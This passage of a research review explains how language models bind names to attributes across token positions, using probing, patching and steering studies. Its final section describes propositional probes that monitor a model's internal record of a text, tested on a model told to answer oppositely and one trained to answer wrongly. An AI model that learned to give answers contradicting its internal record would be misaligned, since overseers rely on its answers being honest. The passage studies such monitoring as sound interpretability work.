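Only the first follows from the architecture. The others hold for "Alice lives in France" in a short prompt, but each can fail in ordinary text.

### When the entity comes last

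In "The tall one is Alice", the name comes after the attribute, so the state at "Alice" can contain both, but the state at "tall" cannot contain the name. If a single position holds the complete fact, it must be that of the entity or the attribute, whichever comes last. But the model might instead keep the value at "tall" and store only a link to it at "Alice".

In one of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks, the answer comes before the word that the question repeats. The text contains statements such as "The square is green", and the question asks which shape is green. They replaced the state at the shape with one from another text and froze the state at the colour. The model had computed the colour's state after reading "square", so that state could have held the old shape. If the model had taken its answer from there, the replacement would not have changed the answer. Among the tasks on which they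 repeated this experiment, they note a failure only for the biographies described below, so the answer evidently followed the shape's own token.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that put the object first, as in "The apple is in Box 0", which makes the box the last member. In CodeLlama-13B, they found a circuit like the earlier one in LLaMA-7B. The box's number supplies only the object's place in the list, and the final position takes the object from the object's own token. Patching the final position confirmed that the signal in middle layers encodes the object's place in the list, not the object itself.

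They also tested where the link itself is, using instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They took the hidden state at one token and erased the directions a probe used to tell that the watch was in the box. When they did this at the "1" in certain early layers, the model left out the watch but still named the other contents of the box. Erasing the same information at "watch" had a smaller effect.

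So the last member seems to hold the link, while the value stays at its own token in either order. This also fits the pointer from "tea" back to "Tim" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed. A decoder could find the complete fact in the last member's state, but that isn't a reliable guide to where the model gets the value. If someone asked what Alice is like after "The tall one is Alice", the model would probably use her name to find "tall" and take the answer from that token. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments introduced a person by an attribute.

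### Direct binding in a multiple-choice task

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the last member seems to hold the value as well. The model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative and answer with a letter. The prompt listed the options before the review, for instance "C: Negative" on one line and "A: Positive" on the next, so the model had to link letters to options before reaching the review that determined the answer. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this format, so they used tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

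A second prompt swapped the letters, giving "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". They copied hidden states from this prompt into the first one, starting at the end of each line and including more tokens each time. When they copied nothing, the model followed the first prompt, and when they copied whole lines, it followed the second. But copying just "ative", the end of "Negative", and the whitespace after it was enough to switch almost all the answers.

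These two tokens have the same text in both prompts, and "Negative" is the first option in both. If the model used binding IDs, the tokens' states would contain only "Negative" and the label for the first pair, so copying them would not change the answers. The answers did change, so the states must have contained information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, because the model attaches the letter to the option without a shared abstract label.

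They treat the option as the entity and the letter as its attribute, so in this task the fact is at the entity's tokens. This contradicts the claim as stated but agrees with the rule about the last member.

Their experiment leaves open whether "ative" holds the letter itself or a pointer to it. Both letters occur in both prompts, so a pointer to "A" could have led the model to the "A" on the second line of the first prompt, with the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated these possibilities in their lists by using a word that was missing from one of the texts. A similar test would work here. If the second prompt used B for "Negative" and the model then answered B, the letter itself must have come with the copied states. Without that test, the result is strong evidence against a purely abstract label in this task, but weaker evidence that one position holds the complete fact. It also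 comes from one task and one model from 2023, so it is little evidence of how common direct binding is.

### Attributes that span a sentence

Feng and Steinhardt also used short biographies as attributes. The text gives a name and a description, usually one sentence long, and the model has to infer the person's occupation. Replacing the name's state worked as before, but replacing the attribute's state did not. They had replaced only the state of the first token in each biography.

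This failure is expected in a left-to-right model, because the first word of a description cannot contain an occupation that only the later words imply. The experiment therefore shows that the first token is not enough, but it does not show where the model keeps the occupation. The model might gather the description at the end of the sentence, or leave the clues spread over many tokens and combine them when it reaches the question. Replacing the whole sentence first and then only its last token could distinguish these two possibilities.

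Some evidence suggests that the end of a sentence can hold an entity's attribute. Bogdan and Lindsey described each character in four sentences that implied a trait such as calmness or bravery. They read the hidden states at the four full stops because preliminary tests suggested that full stops encode traits more robustly than random tokens. A probe on a middle layer of Qwen3-32B recovered a character's trait almost perfectly from the full stops in that character's own description, although the trait was also readable on the next character's tokens. A full stop can therefore hold information that no single word in the description states, but the model may still use the words of the description when it answers.

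### Facts the model already knows

For facts learned in training, models gather attributes at the entity's own tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave models a subject and a relation and had them supply the attribute. By blocking attention between positions, they found that the final position receives information first from the relation words and then from the subject.

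They describe the process in three steps. Early in the network, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, add many of the subject's attributes to the state at its last token. Meanwhile, the final position takes in the relation. Attention at the final position then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's state. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the state at "Tower" could contain Paris before the model processes "is in".

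This is consistent with the left-to-right argument, because the attributes come from the model's weights and not from later words. But it complicates experiments on binding. In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", France is itself a familiar subject, so the same process could add Paris to the state at "France". This is one way the attribute position could hold the answer as well as the country.

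When the prompt states a fact the model may already know, the subject's token matters less. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Phi-2 on questions accompanied by a passage that contained the answer. Through attention, the attribute's token in the passage contributed about five times as much to the final position as the subject in the question did. Blocking attention from the final position to that subject lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5 percent. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the same two models on more than 1,200 known facts. The subject's last token had a smaller effect on the answer when a passage was present, and information went directly from the attribute's token to the final position.

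Both results are consistent with the subject's token gathering attributes learned in training, but they suggest that the model relies on those attributes less when it can copy the answer from the text. The subject's small role in the second study may partly reflect the content of the passages, which GPT-4 wrote. If a passage mentions only one plausible answer, the model can copy it without linking it to the subject. A passage about two subjects with competing answers would test binding more directly.

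### Second mentions and pronouns

There is little direct evidence on whether a second "Alice", later in the text, holds France.

Tang and colleagues come closest, with texts that mention a box several times. If the peach is in Box 1 and the text then says "Put the watch into Box 1", the second "1" could hold both the peach and the watch. They trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects to detect whether that object was in the box just mentioned. In the table, recall is the share of the box's contents that the probes detected, and precision is the share of the detected objects that were really in the box.

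| Token | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in an instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" in "Box 1 contains the" | CodeLlama-13B | 63% | 57% |

The model thus represented the box's contents poorly at later mentions of the box, even when the mention was part of the question, and much better at the final token, from which it produces the answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model brings the contents together only after the question has named the box.

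However, they trained the probes for instructions only on the last layer. No layer follows it, so later tokens can't attend to the states it outputs. If the second "1" holds a list of contents that the model uses, the list must be there in an earlier layer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against storage at later mentions.

Other experiments test the reverse, whether the words around a name store the name. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" They stopped all other tokens from attending to the name, but let the final position attend to everything. If the name's own token were enough, the model should still have copied the name. Instead, almost half the answers were a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

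In two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or none, and the final position's attention to the name dropped sharply in late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its original strength, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. The surrounding words had therefore helped the final position attend to the name, but they may not have contained the name themselves.

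He and colleagues conclude that the surrounding words do not generally store the name. The exceptions are descriptions that are true of the person and closely associated with them. "A physicist" can sometimes hold enough information for the model to produce "Einstein", whereas "an athlete" is false and "a human" is too general. That exception depends on what the model learned in training, so it does not apply to an invented Alice who lives in France. The experiments concern names, not attributes, but they show why a drop in accuracy after blocking a second "Alice" would not prove that France was stored there.

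Even less is known about pronouns. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found attention heads that represent which expressions refer to the same entity, pick out the entities that can form a group, and pass this to the part of the model that predicts a pronoun. This explains how a model produces "they" but doesn't show what the state at "they" contains afterwards. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models reuse the right pronoun for a person, and notes that no earlier paper on mechanisms had studied this directly.

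It is therefore an open question whether "she" gathers Alice's country. To test this with a patch, one could take "Alice lives in France. She likes tea", replace the state at "She" with its state from a text in which Alice lives in Thailand, freeze the states at every other token of the text, and ask the model where she lives. If the answer changed to Thailand, the state at "She" would hold information about her country that the model uses.

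### When the attribute changes

A model that reads in both directions can store an updated fact at the words that first stated it. Li and colleagues found this in the encoders of BART and T5, using texts about beakers. They trained separate probes for the words of a beaker's initial description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", to recover its contents after all the later instructions. The probe for the colour word worked best. Probes for words from another beaker's description did barely better than the 32.4% achieved by always guessing the most common contents.

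Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use these states. Two texts began with the same descriptions of the beakers, but the first beaker is then emptied in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the encoder's states for the first text, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding states from the second text. The combined states should represent two empty beakers, although neither text described that situation. T5 then wrote a next instruction consistent with both beakers being empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it used the unmixed states from each text. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

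In both models, the description of a beaker held its current contents, most clearly at the attribute position. This information was less localized in texts from a game about rooms and objects. T5 probes got every fact about an object right in 97.6% of cases when reading its last mention and 95.9% when reading its first. Reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

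A left-to-right model can't revise the original statement. It can store the new fact at a later token, or keep the old fact and apply the change when someone asks. Oh and Demberg tested these possibilities in Gemma2-9B using their texts about swapping the contents of two boxes. If the full stop after the swap held the new contents of every box, copying its state from another text should change the answers about all of them. But the copy affected only the box that the original question was about. Copying the state at the final colon had a stronger effect and worked for all the boxes.

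The colon comes after the question and holds the answer in late layers, so comparing it with the full stop is less informative than it looks. The full stop's limited effect is better evidence that the model had not stored a complete new list of contents there. The model had some information about the swap before the question, but it seems to have worked out the swap's consequences afterwards.

Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with instructions to add, remove and move objects. At the final "the", probes detected whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes trained to identify which of the seven boxes an object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. These scores cover only objects that the text had mentioned. The contents of the other boxes were of little use at the final position, but probes also did poorly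 at the box numbers, which supports the same conclusion.

The model removes objects in a surprisingly crude way, in effect marking an object as removed without using the box it was removed from. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could recover which object had left which box from the state at "jar" and, even more accurately, from the state at "2". But when Tang and colleagues erased this information at one token at a time, erasing it at "jar" in early layers made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at "2" did not.

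That works as long as each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where it should fail and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Text | Question about | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
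| The peach starts in Box 1. One instruction takes it out, and the next puts it into Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The instruction about the hat makes no sense as written, so a reader might also take it to mean Box 3. The pills are a fairer test, and both models still often removed the wrong one. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark at the object in the failed cases, the pill came back 73% of the time in CodeLlama and 74% in Llama. The peach came back only 24% of the time in CodeLlama and 50% in Llama, probably because the model also has to keep track of which instruction came last.

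A decoder that reads the box's number in such an instruction could therefore identify the right box even when the model goes on to apply the removal to every box.

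## Two entities on one token

A box's number in an instruction can thus hold information that the model does not use. Bogdan and Lindsey found a more systematic case in lists of characters, where the tokens that describe one character also hold the previous character's attribute. The model uses this copy for some questions but not for others.

They wanted to know whether a single token can represent two entities at once. The model doesn't need such a token to answer a question about one person, because the state at "France" concerns Alice, the state at "Thailand" concerns Bob, and the model can use the relevant one. But a question comparing two people might be easier to answer if some token held information about both.

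### A probe with several slots

An ordinary probe has one direction for each attribute. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe that finds "tall" on Alice's tokens may miss it on Bob's tokens, because the model may encode Alice's height in a different direction there. Even if the probe found "tall" on Bob's tokens, it wouldn't show whether Alice or Bob was tall.

Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several classifiers together, which they call *slots*, and let the probe learn when to use each one. Slot k has a weight matrix W_k, which turns the hidden state h_t at token t into a score for every trait. Each character e, numbered by place in the list, has a router R_e, which turns the same hidden state into a weight for every slot:

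α(e, t) = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

z(k, t) = W_kᵀ h_t

p(e, t) = softmax(Σ_k α(e, t, k) z(k, t))

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The result, p(e, t), gives the probability of each trait for character e, as read from token t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two slots and two traits. On one of Bob's tokens, the first slot gives "cool" a score of 6 and "tall" 0, and the second gives "tall" 6 and "cool" 0. Bob's router puts 0.9 of its weight on the first slot, and Alice's router puts 0.9 on the second. For Alice, "tall" then scores 5.4 and "cool" 0.6, which makes "tall" about 99% likely. For Bob, the scores are reversed, so the probe assigns each person the right trait from a single hidden state.

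The researchers did not specify what any slot was for. Training adjusted all the slots and routers together to reduce a single error:

L = Σ_e Σ_t CrossEntropy(p(e, t), y_e)

Here y_e is the character's true trait, and the second sum covers every recorded token from the start of that character's description onwards.

### What the probe read

Each of the 10,000 prompts described eight characters for a story. Every character had one of 15 traits, such as athletic, patient, honest or calm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote four sentences implying that trait. One calm character, for example, watches raindrops on windowpanes and carries smooth stones from riverbeds.

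Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the hidden states at the four full stops of each description, at layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. This gave 32 states per prompt. From each state, the probe predicted the trait of every character introduced so far, for a total of 144 predictions per prompt. They kept a fifth of the prompts for testing.

With four slots, the probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and was still highly accurate for that trait on the next character's full stops. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first character, whose trait remained readable deep into the list.

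The slots had the same roles throughout the list. The *current-entity slot* encoded the trait of the character the text was describing, and the *prior-entity slot* encoded the trait of the character just before. The directions that encode Alice's trait on Bob's tokens therefore also encode Bob's trait on Carol's tokens. These slots are defined relative to the current token, whereas an order label such as "second" is defined relative to the start of the list and stays with Bob throughout.

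The table shows the probe's accuracy over all characters and full stops.

| Model and text | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, list | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, list | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, list | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, conversation | 29.2% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

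These averages are low because most predictions concern characters from further back. With one slot, the probe has to give the same answer for every character at a token, since there is only one slot to route to. If all traits are equally likely, a probe that always named the current character's trait and matched the others only by luck would score about 27%. Two slots that read the current and previous characters perfectly and matched the others by luck would score about 46%. The measured scores of 29.7% and 47.0% are close to these figures, so the gain from the second slot is about what we would expect from reading one more character. The third slot adds less, mostly by picking up characters further back, especially the first.

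This probe is more flexible than a linear one because it multiplies two quantities that depend on the hidden state, so the pattern it finds might come more from the routers than from the model. To check, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate linear classifier for every combination of full stop and character. Accuracy was lower overall, at 50.3%, but the pattern was broadly the same. They think the multi-slot probe was more accurate because it can pool examples from different places in the list.

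The two slots read from nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of only .11 between their weights. They also arrange the traits differently. When Bogdan and Lindsey compared the similarities between all pairs of traits in the two slots, the correlation was only .34. A rotation would preserve these similarities, so the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

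Separate directions can mislead researchers who label parts of a hidden state automatically. A common method breaks the state into many directions, called features, and labels each one by the texts where it is most active. A feature for "the previous character is tall" would be most active in passages about a different character.

The same two slots, one for the current entity and one for the prior entity, appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. A further slot was used for characters that the same speaker had introduced earlier. No slot was specific to the user or the assistant, even when they described themselves. The additional slots varied between models, and Qwen3-0.6B had only the first two. The slots were also not cleanly separated when one turn described several characters, so only the current-entity and prior-entity slots are well supported.

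The correlation of .11 describes the probe's weights, which may not match the directions that the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into features and removed different sets of them from the model. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour.

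### Which questions depend on the copy

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests of 200 trials each, using lists of six characters described in short sentences such as "Alice is tall". Each test changed the tokens of the character after the one in question.

| Question | Change to the next character's tokens | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Patching | Shifted towards the predicted name |
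| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Steering | More likely to report a conflict |
| Is anyone tall? | Patching | Almost none |
| Who is the tall one? | Patching | Almost none |

For the first question, the list runs Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Elaine, so Bob comes after Alice. A second list swaps the names Alice and Carol, so David comes after Alice. The researchers copied the states at all four tokens of Bob's sentence and of David's sentence from the second list into the first. These sentences have the same words in both lists, and only the information about who came before them differs. The patch made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely.

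An order label can't explain this change, because David is fifth in both lists. The model must have retrieved his name partly through information on his tokens that identified Alice as the previous character. Replacing only the keys, which determine where attention goes, had a larger effect than replacing only the values, which determine what it copies. This is consistent with the model attending to a token marked "previous character: Alice" and then copying the name there. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this mechanism to an induction head that works with whole characters instead of tokens.

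The patching test goes beyond the probe result by showing that the next character's tokens carry a usable record of who came before. It doesn't show that this record lies in the directions the probe found, because the probe decoded traits while the question depends on names, and patching transfers everything in a state.

### Why one test used steering

The second question is whether any adjacent characters have opposite traits. In the original list, none do. Patching would not be a fair test here. If Alice were uncool and Bob cool, the model's state at "cool" might already encode that their traits conflict. Patching that state into another list would then transfer this conclusion along with Alice's trait, and it would be unclear which had changed the answer.

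Bogdan and Lindsey therefore added an artificial vector to the state, which is called *steering*. From 1,000 other lists, they calculated v(x), the average state at a character's trait word when the previous character had trait x. If Alice is tall and Bob is cool, the vector they added at "cool" was

Δ = λ (v(uncool) − v(tall))

This should make the state represent the previous character as uncool instead of tall, while still representing Bob as cool. They set λ to 0.1 because stronger steering disrupted the model's answers, producing, for example, the answer that Bob's trait was unknown. They added the vector at every layer, so its effect accumulated even at this small scale.

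Adding this vector to the input of the feed-forward layers at "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Adding it to the keys and values instead did not produce a conflict. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layers at Bob's token combine his trait with Alice's. If they are right, the copy lets the model compare the two characters before it has seen the question, or at least before it reaches the answer.

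Testing both directions matters because any added vector may damage the state. Steering Alice's own token in the feed-forward layers made "yes" more likely in both directions, which suggests damage rather than a detected conflict. At "cool", the two directions had opposite effects, which is better evidence that the model detects a conflict. Still, the vector is artificial, so the unmodified model may not detect conflicts this way.

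### Where the copy goes unused

For the question "Is anyone tall?", the original list describes Alice as funny and the second describes her as tall. Replacing the states at Alice's tokens with those from the second list made the model more likely to answer yes. Doing the same at Bob's tokens had almost no effect.

This negative result is more convincing than most. If the model could use the copy on Bob's tokens, one match with "tall" should have been enough. Nothing else in the list contradicted that match, since Alice being funny doesn't rule out that somebody is tall.

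For "Who is the tall one?", the second list swaps the traits of Alice and Carol. Patching the tokens of Alice and Carol moved the answer from Alice towards Carol, but patching the tokens of Bob and David, who follow them, did not. Bob's and David's tokens might still hold a weak copy of the traits that was outweighed by the original, since Alice's own tokens still marked her as tall. Bogdan and Lindsey also mention that steering along the prior-entity directions had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

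The separate directions may explain why these questions bypass the copy. If the current-entity and prior-entity slots used the same direction for "tall", an attention head that matches on "tall" would match both Alice's and Bob's tokens, and the model might name Bob. Keeping the copy in another direction prevents this mistake, but it also prevents the head from matching the copy. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

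The difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses also matters for He and colleagues' conclusion that the words around a name generally don't store it. Their result would have been the same if those words held a copy of the name in directions that the copying heads don't read, so a probe might still find the name there.

The evidence that a probe can read the prior-entity slot and the evidence about whether the model uses it come from different kinds of text, which weakens the case against the slot. The probe read traits that four sentences implied, while the interventions changed traits that the text stated in a word. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) suggests that this difference can matter. In dialogues where a model had to infer its partner's expertise, probes could decode the expertise in early layers, but changing it affected the output only past the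 middle of the network. An attribute that the text stated directly did not show the same delay.

The failed patches in *Slot Machines* replaced the states at every layer, so depth alone can't explain why they failed. The conflict test shows that the short lists contain some prior-entity information, since its steering vectors came from such lists. But *Slot Machines* does not report the multi-slot probe's accuracy on these lists, so readers can't compare how readable the copy is with how little it is used on the same text. The interventions were also limited to Qwen3-32B by default, and all the lists were short and artificial. It is unknown whether the copy also goes unused for the same questions in other models, or in a novel or a legal document.

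### Forcing two bindings onto one token

In a list, the model can always go back to Alice's own tokens. To remove that option, Bogdan and Lindsey used the sentence "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks". They then had the model complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares".

In the first sentence, both facts become complete at "food". No earlier token can hold what Alice prepares or what Bob consumes. The same goes for "drinks" in the second sentence. And it would not help the model simply to add up the people and actions that belong to each object:

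food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

The two sums are the same, so the problem of the red square and the blue circle recurs inside one hidden state. The grid that Dai and colleagues found would have the same problem. If Alice and preparing are number 1, and Bob and consuming are number 2, then food belongs in cells (1, 1) and (2, 2), and drinks in cells (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs of cells have the midpoint (1.5, 1.5). The problem did not arise in their stories because each attribute belonged to exactly one entity and one relation.

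There were 100 such texts with four questions each, and two controls. In the *separated* control, each fact has its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." In the *flipped* control, the object comes first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

With two objects to choose from, guessing gives 50%. A model could reach 75% by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other, so that score isn't a success either. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the stronger model did better.

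Most models were nearly perfect on the separated control, so they could process the words and keep track of four facts. They also did much better on the flipped control, which still has two people and one object in a sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey take this as evidence that the difficulty comes from storing and retrieving two bindings at one token.

But the flipped control also makes the sentence easier to parse, because each verb stands next to its person and refers to an object already named. A model might read "Alice prepares" as a complete statement, as in "Alice prepares for the exam", and link food only to Bob. A model that always made this mistake could still answer the questions about consuming, so it would score about 75%. This could explain scores near that level, but not Qwen3-32B's, which were close to 50%. Testing verbs that require an object would help separate the two explanations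 for the stronger models.

Bogdan and Lindsey also suggest that the failure may follow from the limited use of the prior-entity slot, but they didn't examine the hidden states at "food". They had planned to study how models store two bindings on one token, but the open models, whose hidden states they could have examined, failed the task.

### How a model might succeed

Bogdan and Lindsey propose three ways the better models might solve it. In the first, *conjunctive encoding*, the model combines each person and action into one vector, then adds these vectors. The state at "food" then contains "Alice-prepares" and "Bob-consumes", while the state at "drinks" contains "Bob-prepares" and "Alice-consumes", so the sums differ. They note that the binding label on an object seems to depend partly on the verb, which could provide such a combination.

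The second possibility is that the state has a separate slot for each fact. One slot would hold Alice and preparing, the other Bob and consuming, and the model could use the slots to tell which entity goes with which action. The third is that the model avoids the problem by storing the facts on different neighbouring tokens, for instance Alice's at "food" and Bob's at the full stop.

Patching could distinguish the third explanation from the others. If the facts are on different tokens, replacing the state at "food" should change the answer about only one person, and replacing the state at the full stop should change the answer about the other. The first two explanations would be harder to tell apart, because in both, all the information is in one state. That would require testing whether "prepares" has the same direction whoever does the preparing, as slots imply, or a different one for each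 person.

No published study appears to have run these tests on a model that handles the sentences. Outside researchers can't patch Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro because their hidden states are not public. The closest later evidence is in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which covers 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters.

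One of Qin and colleagues' texts says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. Conjunctive encoding might put a vector for "has mother Alice" at "Beth". To test this, they replaced the states at the first "Beth" with the states at "Eve" from a text in which Eve is Daisy's daughter. If those states contained "has mother Daisy", the models should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, the models treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, as if Eve had replaced Beth in the family. This happened in every model that could do the underlying task.

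In most settings, the name and the place in the family also combined by addition. The researchers estimated the difference between two places from texts about one person, then used it to swap two other people's places. This agrees with earlier evidence for separate values and labels and counts against a vector that combines an action with a particular name.

Replacing Beth's state with Eve's doesn't rule out conjunctive encoding altogether, because a model could combine "prepares" with an abstract label such as "first person", and the replacement would leave that combination unchanged. Each name in these texts also completes only one relationship at a time, so the experiments never required one token to hold two bindings.

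The failure may matter less when a model can write out its reasoning, which none of these tests allowed. Bogdan and Lindsey note that reasoning models often restate "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" as two sentences. Each fact then has its own token. When a model mentions an earlier character again in its reasoning, that character can also return to the current-entity slot, where the model can use the information directly.

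## Which position to decode to learn who has which property

No single token is always the right one to read to learn from a model's hidden states that Alice lives in France. The table covers positions in the text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. Where does Bob live?", followed by the start of an answer, for a left-to-right model. Entries marked "measured" are based on probing or replacing the state at such a position, usually in another text. Entries marked "inferred" extend those results to this text.

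| Position | What it holds | What a decoder could report | What it could not report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Alice" | The name and the label "first" | Alice, the first person | France, which comes later | Label measured; absence of France follows from one-way attention |
| "France" | The country and the label "first"; in newer models with long lists, also something about Alice's identity | France, and that it belongs to the first person | Alice's name, at least not reliably | Country and label measured; how well a decoder could name Alice is unknown |
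| Full stop after "France" | Probably France as the current person's country | France | Bob or Thailand, which come later | Measured for character traits, inferred for countries |
| First "Bob" | The name, the label "second" and perhaps a copy of France | Bob, and perhaps the previous person's country | Thailand, which comes later | Label measured; copy measured on later words about the next character, inferred for the name itself |
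| "Thailand" | The country, the label "second" and perhaps a copy of France | Thailand, and that it belongs to the second person | Bob's name, at least not reliably | As for "France"; copy inferred for countries |
| Final position before retrieval | The label "second", often with the queried name or a pointer to the answer's token | That the question concerns the second person | Thailand | Measured |
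| Final position after retrieval | Thailand | Thailand | That Alice lives in France | Answer measured; absence of other facts inferred from probes for objects in boxes |

The table suggests two ways to recover a fact. One is to ask the model where Bob lives and read the final position after retrieval, but this yields only the fact asked about, which the model is about to output anyway. The other is to read the positions of "Bob" and "Thailand" separately and match their labels. This requires no question, covers everyone in the text, and may still work when the model's answer is wrong.

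### Reading two positions and matching them

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt took the second route in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their decoder turns hidden states into a list of statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They used Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers, and texts about two named people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so a correct list has six statements.

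The algorithm has three steps:

1. A probe for names goes through the tokens and picks out those whose states represent a name.
2. Three more probes do the same for countries, occupations and foods.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the algorithm compares its state with the state of every name and assigns it to the most similar one.

Each probe has one vector per value, for example one for France and one for Peru. Each vector is the average state for its value minus the average over all values. The probe outputs the value whose vector has the highest dot product with the state, or returns nothing if every product is below a threshold, because most tokens don't represent a country.

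The comparison in the third step should depend on the labels alone. Otherwise "nurse" might match a woman's name because the words are related. The similarity of two states is

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

Here z_s and z_t are the states at layer 15, U contains 50 of the 5,120 directions, and S gives each direction a weight. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found these directions with a Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how small changes to a name's state and an attribute's state interact. To check them, they swapped only the part of the states along these directions between two people. The model then swapped the people's attributes. This also worked in texts about three people, although the directions came from texts about two. Random directions could not do this without also changing the names or attributes themselves.

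### How accurate the statements are

They trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly and restricted its answers to the possible values.

The table gives two measures. The first is the share of texts for which the output contained exactly the six correct statements. The second, overlap, is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the only error is one country assigned to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, and the text counts as a failure on the first measure.

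| Text | Probes, all correct | Probes, overlap | Questions, all correct | Questions, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, misleading instruction | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Short stories, misleading instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, misleading instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
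| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

Replacing the 50 directions with random ones lowered the overlap on the template sentences to 0.33. Reading all six values correctly but assigning them all to the same person would give the same score, since the decoded and true statements would share three out of nine distinct ones. So almost everything the method gets right about who has which property depends on those directions.

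The errors in the stories come partly from the probes for single values. In the English stories, the probes found exactly the right set of names in 99% of texts, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of stories. The measured 55% is lower, so the matching probably causes some errors too. In Spanish, the food probe was right in only 58% of texts, and the same calculation gives 35%, compared with the measured 26%.

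### When the model's answer is wrong

The misleading instruction, "Always answer the opposite," came before the text, so it could have affected every state the probes read. If it had come after the text, it could not have changed the states at the names and countries, and the probes' accuracy could not have dropped. In the test, their accuracy hardly changed, while the model's direct answers became much worse. This is good evidence that the instruction changed how the model answered and left its record of the text mostly intact.

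The last row of the table gives results for a version of the model trained to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes still recovered many of the facts but did worse than on the original model. Either the training changed the model's record of the text, or the record survived in a form that the old probes fit less well.

A third test used the texts about a nurse and a CEO, where the model had to recover each person's gender. Both the direct answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against stereotypes, but the probes' accuracy fell much less. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt conclude that bias affects both how the model links attributes to people and how it answers questions afterwards. A decoder can avoid the bias in answering, but it will reproduce any bias in the links because it reads them as the model recorded them.

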